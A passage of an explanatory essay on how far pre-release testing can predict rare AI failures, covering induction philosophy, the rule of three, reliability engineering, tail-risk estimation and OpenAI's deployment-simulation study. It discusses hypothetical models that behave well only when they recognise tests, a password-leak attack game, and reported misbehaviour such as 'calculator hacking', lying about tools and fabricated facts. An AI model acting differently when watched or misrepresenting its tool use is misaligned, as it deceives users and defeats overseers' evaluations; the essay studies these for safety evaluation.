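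But many other rules have the same virtue. Suppose testers have seen no failures in n trials. Reichenbach's rule gives a failure rate of zero. Another rule adds 100/n to that rate, which gives 10% after 1,000 trials and 0.01% after a million. The two estimates converge in the long run, but the company has to decide on release long before then. Reichenbach replied that his rule was simpler and carried the smallest risk.

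Reichenbach also compared induction to fishing in an unexplored sea, where it is better to cast a net than to be certain of catching nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objected that this assumes trying has no downside. For AI, the downside depends heavily on how one tries, since testing takes computing time and wages, whereas learning from incidents means waiting for people to be injured. Reichenbach's argument is therefore a reason to try testing first, though it can't show that either method will work.

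Bayesians replace all-or-nothing justification with degrees of belief. They start with a probability for each hypothesis and use Bayes' rule to revise it as evidence comes in. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E,

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Let A be "the assistant gives correct doses" and B be "it gives correct doses only until 1 January 2027". Both predict every result before that date equally well, so their likelihood ratio is 1. A tester who starts out thinking A is a thousand times more probable than B will think exactly the same after a million tests run before that date.

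Evidence can count much more strongly against a switch that depends on recognising a test. Let C be "the assistant gives correct doses only when it recognises a test, and otherwise an overdose". Suppose the testers disguise their questions so that the assistant would recognise each one only half the time, independently of the others. Each correct answer then doubles the odds in favour of A over C, and ten correct answers multiply them by 1,024. If the assistant recognises every test, the odds stay the same. Measuring how often real models recognise tests is therefore worthwhile.

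Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting probabilities, and Henderson reports that philosophers have largely given up trying to derive them from reason alone. Many Bayesian calculations also assume that the order of the observations makes no difference. This assumption is a mathematical version of the uniformity principle, and an assistant that behaves differently after release violates it.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest where the starting probabilities might come from. Their method favours hypotheses that a short computer program could express, given everything the observer already has. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play only to a reader who already knows it by heart. They prove that no rival method can predict much better except to the extent that its program already contains information about the answer. No tester could run the method itself, because it is impossible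 to compute exactly. Applied loosely to the assistant, it would count against a switch set to an arbitrary date, since the date takes extra code to write down. It would count less against a switch triggered by tests if the assistant already had some way of recognising them.

### What has to be true for a result to carry over

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that the search for a general justification was a mistake. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and nobody should rely on the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton argues that every inductive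 inference depends on facts like these for its justification, and since they hold only in particular domains, "all induction is local".

He would deal with hidden switches in the same way. No general rule separates "green" from "grue", but particular facts about a subject can rule out a sudden change in it. Whether a test is good also depends on such facts. When a lamp stops working, replacing the bulb is a good test of whether a burnt-out bulb is the cause, because people know that a new bulb is very unlikely to fix any other fault in a lamp.

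Suppose that, before release, testers replay 200,000 of last month's conversations using the new version of the health assistant, and it recommends ten times the right dose in 22 of them. They want to conclude that it will do so in about 11 of every 100,000 conversations next month.

The testers need to know that the company will release the same weights with the same instructions and the same filter. This is most like the bismuth case, since the copies contain identical numbers and an engineer can compare the files. The testers also need to know that the assistant's answers depend on the question and not on signs that it is in a test. Using real conversations removes many of those signs, and the testers could add or remove the remaining ones to see whether the answers change. This is more like the wax case, because nobody knows a law for predicting which features of a conversation a language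 model will respond to.

The mix of questions has to stay the same, or the testers have to know how it will change. If flu season starts next month, more parents will ask about fever syrup. Knowing what causes the errors would also help. Suppose that in most of the 22 conversations the assistant had dropped the decimal point in a dose of syrup, turning 2.5 millilitres into 25. The testers could then expect more errors in flu season, and they would know that changing how the assistant handles decimals might prevent most of them.

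If the assistant does respond to signs of testing, the figure of 11 describes only the replay. But the testers would still know that this assistant can recommend a tenfold overdose, because that conclusion relies on little more than the weights being the same. This explains, without relying on Popper, why danger is easier to show than safety. A claim that something can happen usually depends on fewer facts than a claim about how often it will happen, and a claim that it will never happen depends on the most.

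*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a mathematical example of how facts about a system can support predictions from its past behaviour. If a system is competent and chooses the best actions for its goals, its past behaviour narrows what it will do in a new environment to a range of possibilities, though not to a single one. The paper also derives results under weaker assumptions. Someone still has to establish that the assumptions hold for the system in question. An assistant that drops decimal points, for example, does not meet the assumption that it always chooses the best action.

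Norton needs to explain how anyone knows the facts that support an induction. Usually they know them from other inductions, which rest on further facts. In his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he concedes that there is "something like a regress" and that he owes his critics an answer. He had argued in a 2003 paper that the regress ends harmlessly, but the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that a regress leads to much the same scepticism as Hume's circle. A company can usually stop tracing the supporting facts much earlier than either philosopher does. An engineer who compares two files relies on long experience of computers storing numbers correctly, which nobody at the release meeting is likely to dispute.

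An objection that matters more in practice comes from *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), which argues that facts alone won't settle the main disputes about induction because those disputes depend on judgements about standards and aims. Two people at the meeting might agree on every fact about the replay and still disagree about whether 11 in 100,000 is well enough established to justify a release, because they differ about which mistake would be worse.

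### What would change people's minds

Someone who trusts only incidents can say which of the supporting facts they doubt. If they doubt that test questions resemble real ones, a series of replays whose predicted rates matched the rates after release should reduce that doubt. If the rate after release were repeatedly ten times the prediction, defenders of testing should lose confidence in their forecasts until they found which fact they had wrong.

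People who think that tests can never establish safety need evidence that a model contains no hidden switch. They might be persuaded by a method that reliably found switches planted by other teams, including kinds its inventors hadn't thought of, if there were also an explanation of why switches that arise by themselves would look similar when examined with that method. It would be a serious setback if the method passed a model that was later found to have a switch.

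Arvan's argument is different. He holds that every possible record of good behaviour fits infinitely many misaligned rules, so neither a century without incidents nor a perfect set of tests could count against his argument. To change his mind, someone would have to persuade him that the rules fitting a record don't all deserve equal weight. One way might be to point out that he also relies on past behaviour when he expects the police to keep deterring people.

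## What a run of clean tests says about rare failures

Suppose the company releases exactly the version it tested, the test questions are a random sample of what parents will ask, and the assistant can't tell a test from a real conversation. These conditions let a test result carry over to use. But if the testers ask 1,000 questions and see no overdose, the result is still compatible with thousands of overdoses a day.

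### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the assistant recommends an overdose in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no overdose in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want to know how large p could be without making their clean run a surprise. By convention, they set the limit at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

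(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would come out clean.

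| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten days |

The bound doesn't predict the true rate, which may be zero, but it isn't a remote worst case either. The assistant in the earlier example recommends a tenfold dose in 11 of every 100,000 conversations, or 110 times a day. It would pass a test of 1,000 questions about 90% of the time. Testers would need about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once.

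A single overdose in n tests raises the 95% upper bound to about 4.7/n, only some 60% higher than after a clean run. The failure matters mostly because it proves that the assistant can give an overdose and provides the engineers with a case to investigate.

A company could probably afford to run 30 million short conversations, but somebody has to check the answers. At one minute each, a pharmacist would need 500,000 hours, about 250 years of full-time work. Another model could do the scoring. If it missed one overdose in five at random, the bound would rise from 3/n to 3.75/n, which is tolerable. If it made the same mistakes as the assistant, it would pass every overdose, however many tests were run.

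### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a slightly different question, which was how likely the next trial is to fail. Suppose the testers begin by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

1/(n + 2)

that the next one will fail. For 1,000 clean tests this is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day at a million uses. It is lower than the 0.3% from the rule of three because it is an average over all the rates that are still plausible, while 0.3% is close to the top of that range. The two calculations otherwise agree. Someone who starts where Laplace did will be 95% sure, after n clean tests, that the rate is below about 3/n.

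His starting point is odd for a product that engineers have worked on for a year, since it treats an assistant that poisons half its users as no less likely than one that poisons hardly any. Testers who know how earlier versions behaved could reasonably start with more confidence, but most of their final confidence will then come from what they believed before the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of an engineer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To get those odds, she essentially has to believe before testing that the program will run that long.

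Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's rule to whole methods of building software. If a company's method has produced nine products that all met the required standard, the tenth has a 10/11 chance of meeting it and about a 9% chance of failing. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it treats the tenth product as similar to the other nine, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. An AI company that points to its earlier models' good records is making the same argument, usually from fewer than nine models.

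### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this limit long before anyone tested a chatbot. Rules for civil airliners required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophe from each system that only just met the requirement, and an aircraft has many such systems.

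In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to roughly this standard. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. With one copy running, it would take on average more than 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

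Butler and Finelli found one case where enough testing is practical, a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be only 1.32 years. This was little use to them, because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second. The health assistant is closer to the practical case, since a company can run thousands of conversations at once. But for an AI agent that spends eight hours on each task, thirty million tests would take 240 million hours of running time, plus the time needed to read the logs.

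Fixing each fault as it appears helps, but less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers removed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developers can't simply count failure-free hours from before the repair as evidence that the repaired system is reliable.

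*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability but still recommends such testing.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the equivalent calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Even a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of passing this test.

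### A clean record in use

The same reasoning applies to waiting for incidents. Someone who distrusts tests and prefers to wait for evidence from real conversations also has a run of n occasions with no harm, and the upper bound on the rate of harm is still 3/n.

Suppose the company tries the assistant out on 10,000 real conversations a day for a month and hears of no overdoses. If every overdose would have been reported, those 300,000 conversations bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, or ten overdoses a day once the assistant handles a million conversations a day. But the company will hear about only some overdoses. If one in ten led to a report, the trial would count as only 30,000 checked conversations, and the bound would be 1 in 10,000, or a hundred overdoses a day. A test of the same size would be stronger evidence on this point, because the testers read every answer.

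Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for how much comfort to take from a clean record. For an observer with no other knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more is only 1 in 11. For disasters that would happen at most once a year, ten years without one still leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the yearly probability, even if nothing about the systems has changed in that time.

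### Forecasting the worst question

The rule of three considers only whether the assistant failed each test. An answer that came close to recommending an overdose counts the same as one that was clearly safe. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* summarises a method that Erik Jones and colleagues at the company proposed in February 2025 to use more of the information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on another. Each question therefore has its own probability of producing a bad answer, which testers can often estimate even when they have never seen the bad answer.

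If the testers care about one exact reply, they can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. If many different replies would be equally bad, they can ask the same question a hundred or more times and count the bad replies.

They then look only at the riskiest questions and study how the risk climbs as questions become rarer. In this invented example, the testers have asked the health assistant 1,000 questions. One question in 100 has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an overdose, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −5 and −3, so the second exponent is 0.6 times the first. To make the forecast, they assume that the exponent will shrink by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

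| Riskiest question in | Exponent | Chance of an overdose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1 in 63 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.65 | 1 in 4 or 5 | Forecast |

No question in the test had more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an overdose, and the testers may not have seen any overdoses. Yet they would forecast that a million questions will include at least one with more than a 1 in 5 chance of producing an overdose.

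In practice the team fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions instead of joining two points. They converted each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p does. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, set out the fitting in detail. With M test questions, the one with the i-th highest score counts as rarer than all but a share i/(M + 1) of questions. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, the line is

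log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The riskiest of n questions should sit roughly where S is 1/n, so its forecast score is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and reversing the conversion turns the score back into a probability. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that people use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

The testers can use the same line to forecast what share of questions will exceed a given level of risk and the chance that at least one of n conversations will end badly. That chance can be high even when no single question is very risky, because many small risks add up.

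### How good the forecasts were

The Anthropic team tried this on requests for dangerous chemical information, covering 19 substances. In tests such as using 900 questions to predict the risk of the worst question among 90,000, Anthropic reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as a success if the true risk were anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Even so, such a forecast gives far more information than a clean run on 900 questions could.

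Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal curve.

The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different job descriptions, in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being shut down and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But many of those forecasts were easy, because the model had already chosen the bad option more often than not in the test. When it hadn't, the errors were 0.14 for the team's method and 0.18 for the simpler one, and those are the cases where a company would need a forecast. Also, a model that picks "create new policies" from two options may not do anything similar when it is used for real work.

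Most of the chemical forecasts predicted the probability of one specific wording, which takes little compute to calculate. But a user could learn the same thing from many different wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would produce the keyword more than half the time.

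The team forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, for example from 100 questions to nearly 100,000, so that it could check the forecasts. It believes the same line would extend to billions of questions. That is plausible, but a company that goes from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones has to extend the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as many as the study did.

### When the forecast runs too high or too low

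Schwarzer and Niekum, whose work also appeared as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, broke the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder.

T is noise that comes from having only a few extreme scores, and with ten scores it is positive on average. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 questions as about a one in 1,000 case. How rare that question really is depends on which questions happened to be sampled, and the average on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore shows risk rising too steeply, and the forecast tends to be too high.

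C depends on whether the extreme scores follow a straight line. The forecast will be too high if risk climbs more slowly than the line as questions get rarer, and too low if it climbs faster.

The forecast can be much too low when people ask a rare and dangerous kind of question that happens to be missing from the test, because it is then based only on the ordinary questions. This can happen even if the testers drew their questions fairly from the same source as the real ones.

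The abstract of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes the usual tendency to forecast too high as favourable to safety. The full paper rightly qualifies this. The size of the overestimate depends on the model and on the size of the test, so nobody can rely on it as a safety margin, and G can easily outweigh it.

To test the forecast on real conversations, the researchers took prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one sample, which they chose because it showed a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a fairly mild harm, and all the prompts came from one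 collection. Still, a method that usually errs on the high side would be unlikely to forecast too low for all eleven models.

Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits its behaviour. They tested this on a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was a specially optimised attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the average squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

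In an early version without safeguards, training improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, and the highest probability of a password leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The researchers now block changes that would raise a risk score. They also checked whether the trained models had only moved the leak to later in the reply, where the score wouldn't register it. In 8,064 sampled replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also requires scores for a set of questions as large as the deployment it imitates.

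### Making rare failures common

Other methods deal with rare answers to a known question. Most tests ask each question once or a few times, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without tricks to get round the models' training. When they took only the most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, a difference that did not appear in the first test.

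Nobody can afford 10,000 replies to every question, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect replies from that version, and correct for how much likelier it was to produce them. If p(x) is the probability of a reply x under the real model, q(x) its probability under the unsafe one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

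the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the replies from the unsafe version.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version recommend an overdose, and each of those replies is 2,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the real model. The estimated probability that the real model recommends an overdose is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand replies from the real model would most likely include no such recommendation. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, for harms with a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

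The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the real one. If the real assistant sometimes gives overdoses by dropping a decimal point, and the unsafe version gives them by being reckless, the sample will contain few dropped decimal points. The estimate will then usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They estimated events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting where they could best check their answers, they needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the retraining. But the events were simple, such as a particular piece of text appearing, and the models were small, with at most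 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged a factor of about 16.

Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version of it that no longer tends to refuse. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. They report needing up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. They tested one model with 4 billion parameters, measuring how well the method picks out the requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, which is easier than estimating the rate accurately. They also can't yet explain why the trend they observed is a straight line.

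All three of these methods need access to the model's inner workings or its exact probabilities, which outside testers rarely have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs only the replies. It estimates the chance of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above some length, and one in ten of those prompts produces a reply above a greater length, then 1 in 100 prompts produces a reply above the greater length. A few more stages reach much rarer events. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce enormously long replies, using as few as 200 prompts. Length is easy to divide into stages, but it is less clear what the stages would be for an overdose, or for an agent that deletes a database.

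Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different worry, that provoking severe failures may itself be dangerous. Nobody is hurt when a copy of the health assistant recommends the wrong dose to a tester, but it is less clearly safe to test a copy of an agent that someone has deliberately made more willing to attack computers.

### A kind of question that the test lacks

The methods for estimating the probability of rare answers either hold the question fixed or draw it from a distribution that the testers chose. Eshra and colleagues build their prompts from a mathematical formula. They found that the probabilities varied a good deal with the formula, and they warn readers not to take them as rates in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations, which gives a more realistic mix of prompts, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it can't measure sufficiently rare events. Angell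 and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The rule of three and the Anthropic forecast both assume that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution. Littlewood and Strigini wrote of ordinary software in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The Anthropic team studied only changes in the number of questions, and it acknowledges that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new purposes for it. Pernice and Aranguri suspect that the regular pattern in the team's results may owe more to the choice of prompts than to the model, in which case other prompts could produce a different pattern.

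Suppose one conversation in 50,000 is about a syrup bought abroad that is ten times as strong as the local one, and half the time the assistant gives the volume for the local syrup. At a million conversations a day, that comes to ten overdoses a day.

If the testers sample 1,000 real conversations at random, they have only a 2% chance of including one about the foreign syrup. The rule of three still holds if they miss it, because the true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is well below the bound of 0.3%, but that bound is weak. The Anthropic forecast makes a stronger claim, which is easier to get wrong. The riskiest ordinary questions give no sign of the syrup failure, so the forecast could be far too low.

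If the testers write the questions themselves and never think of foreign syrup, even the rule of three fails. Let w be the share of real conversations of the missing kind. A clean run of n tests bounds the failure rate on the other questions at about 3/n, but the assistant might fail every time on the missing kind, so the most the testers can say about the overall rate is that it is below about

3/n + w.

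If w is 1 in 50,000, then 30 million clean tests put an upper bound on the overall rate of slightly over 1 in 50,000, or about 20 overdoses a day. More tests of the same sort would hardly lower that bound. The testers also don't know w, since they don't know that they have left anything out.

In a related result on extrapolation, Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of questions can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. When they drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error of the forecast rose from about 3 to nearly 14. Training the model for that mismatch reduced the error, but only because they had samples of the harsher attacks to train on.

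Once somebody has thought of the foreign syrup, testers need far fewer questions to check for the fault. Asking 3,000 questions about the syrup would reveal it almost at once, and after a repair, 3,000 clean answers would bound the failure rate on such questions at 1 in 1,000. Since questions about the syrup come up in only one conversation in 50,000, they could then add at most about one overdose every fifty days.

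## How well forecasts of model behaviour matched behaviour after release

A company with an earlier assistant in use can look up what people asked it last month, and those records are a better guide to next month's questions than anything testers could make up. Deployment simulation uses the records to forecast how a new model will behave. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared such forecasts with what OpenAI's models did after release. The forecasts were often close, but on average they were no better than assuming that behaviour would not change.

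### How the replay works

Testers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They delete everything that came after each sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. Suppose a parent asked the current health assistant about a fever and then asked how much syrup to give. If the second message is sampled, the new assistant receives both questions and the current assistant's first answer, and it answers the question about syrup.

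Another AI model then grades each new reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the share of replies that contain misbehaviour when the new model, X, continues conversations people had with the old model, Y. They use this to estimate r(X), the rate in X's own conversations with users. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with X and compare the two rates. An automated audit also searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

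The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to a bad answer. In early experiments, the team simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from four "Thinking" models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and anyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of what people do with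 these models. They are also forecasts of bad replies, which may or may not predict harm to people.

### What the team predicted, and when

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model had been in use for over six weeks. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April, so the team couldn't have adjusted the April predictions to fit them. However, a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March predictions.

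Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to guess that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The other was to predict each rate from the model's score on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. That method covered only nine of the 20 behaviours.

Their statistical test gives a p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

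| Predictions for GPT-5.4 | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues corrected a programming error in the challenging-prompts estimates and a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. They reported the less favourable results and say the 0.047 figure shouldn't count as confirmation. The predictions made before the release did not convincingly beat either rival, and no version beat the guess that nothing would change.

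### Where the simulation won and lost

The overall result hides some large successes and failures. These are six of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
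| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed this increase. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

The scoring rule gave those two behaviours a great deal of weight. If a misbehaviour turns up in a share θ of real replies and the forecast was p, the penalty is

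−θ log p − (1 − θ) log(1 − p).

The first term grows with θ, so errors on common behaviours count for more. The simulation's score fell further behind that of the "no change" guess on fabricated facts, where its forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking, where it was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation would have had a better average score than the guess if fabricated facts were excluded, but a much worse one if lying about tools were excluded instead. With only 20 behaviours, the result depends a lot on which ones OpenAI chose to track.

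Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 11 of these for GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecast was closer than the "no change" guess for eight of them. It was closer for only three of the nine steadier behaviours. The emphasis is reasonable, since a company most needs warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much, so a company that trusted the simulation only for large changes would need a second forecast to identify them.

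Across the three updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, there were 13 large changes in the rates of behaviours that the challenging prompts also covered. In the study's most prominent result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

Only four of those 13 changes concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine predictions were retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, and the team counted the resulting ties as misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining changes and the challenging prompts on seven. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method was right in seven of nine. Including small changes is a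 little unfair to the simulation, because some of them are probably noise that no method could predict. Still, the results suggest that the simulation's real advantage is smaller than 12 to seven.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will score well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

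OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If forecasts for the health assistant were that accurate, a forecast of 11 overdoses per 100,000 conversations would typically mean a true rate between 7 and 17. At a million conversations a day, the company could plan for 70 to 170 overdoses a day. If the forecast were as far off as the one for calculator hacking, there would be about 2,300 a day.

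### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. The arithmetic may well be right, but users who believe the model looked something up may trust the answer more than they should.

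This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. However, they ran the audit on an old model after people already knew about the behaviour. Even if the audit included no hint of what to look for, its designers knew there was something to find. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

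The prospective test was less demanding. The team predicted that no new misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and its audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If the audit tends to miss a behaviour in simulated replies, it would probably miss it in real ones too.

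Knowing about calculator hacking did not make its rate easy to forecast. The GPT-5.4 forecast was a fall from 11 per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

### Sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. The team separated these by simulating GPT-5.4 twice, once on GPT-5.2's conversations and once, after release, on GPT-5.4's own:

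forecast/actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)].

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares the simulator with the real product on the same kind of conversation. The two can partly cancel, or fully cancel if, for example, one is 2 and the other is 0.5.

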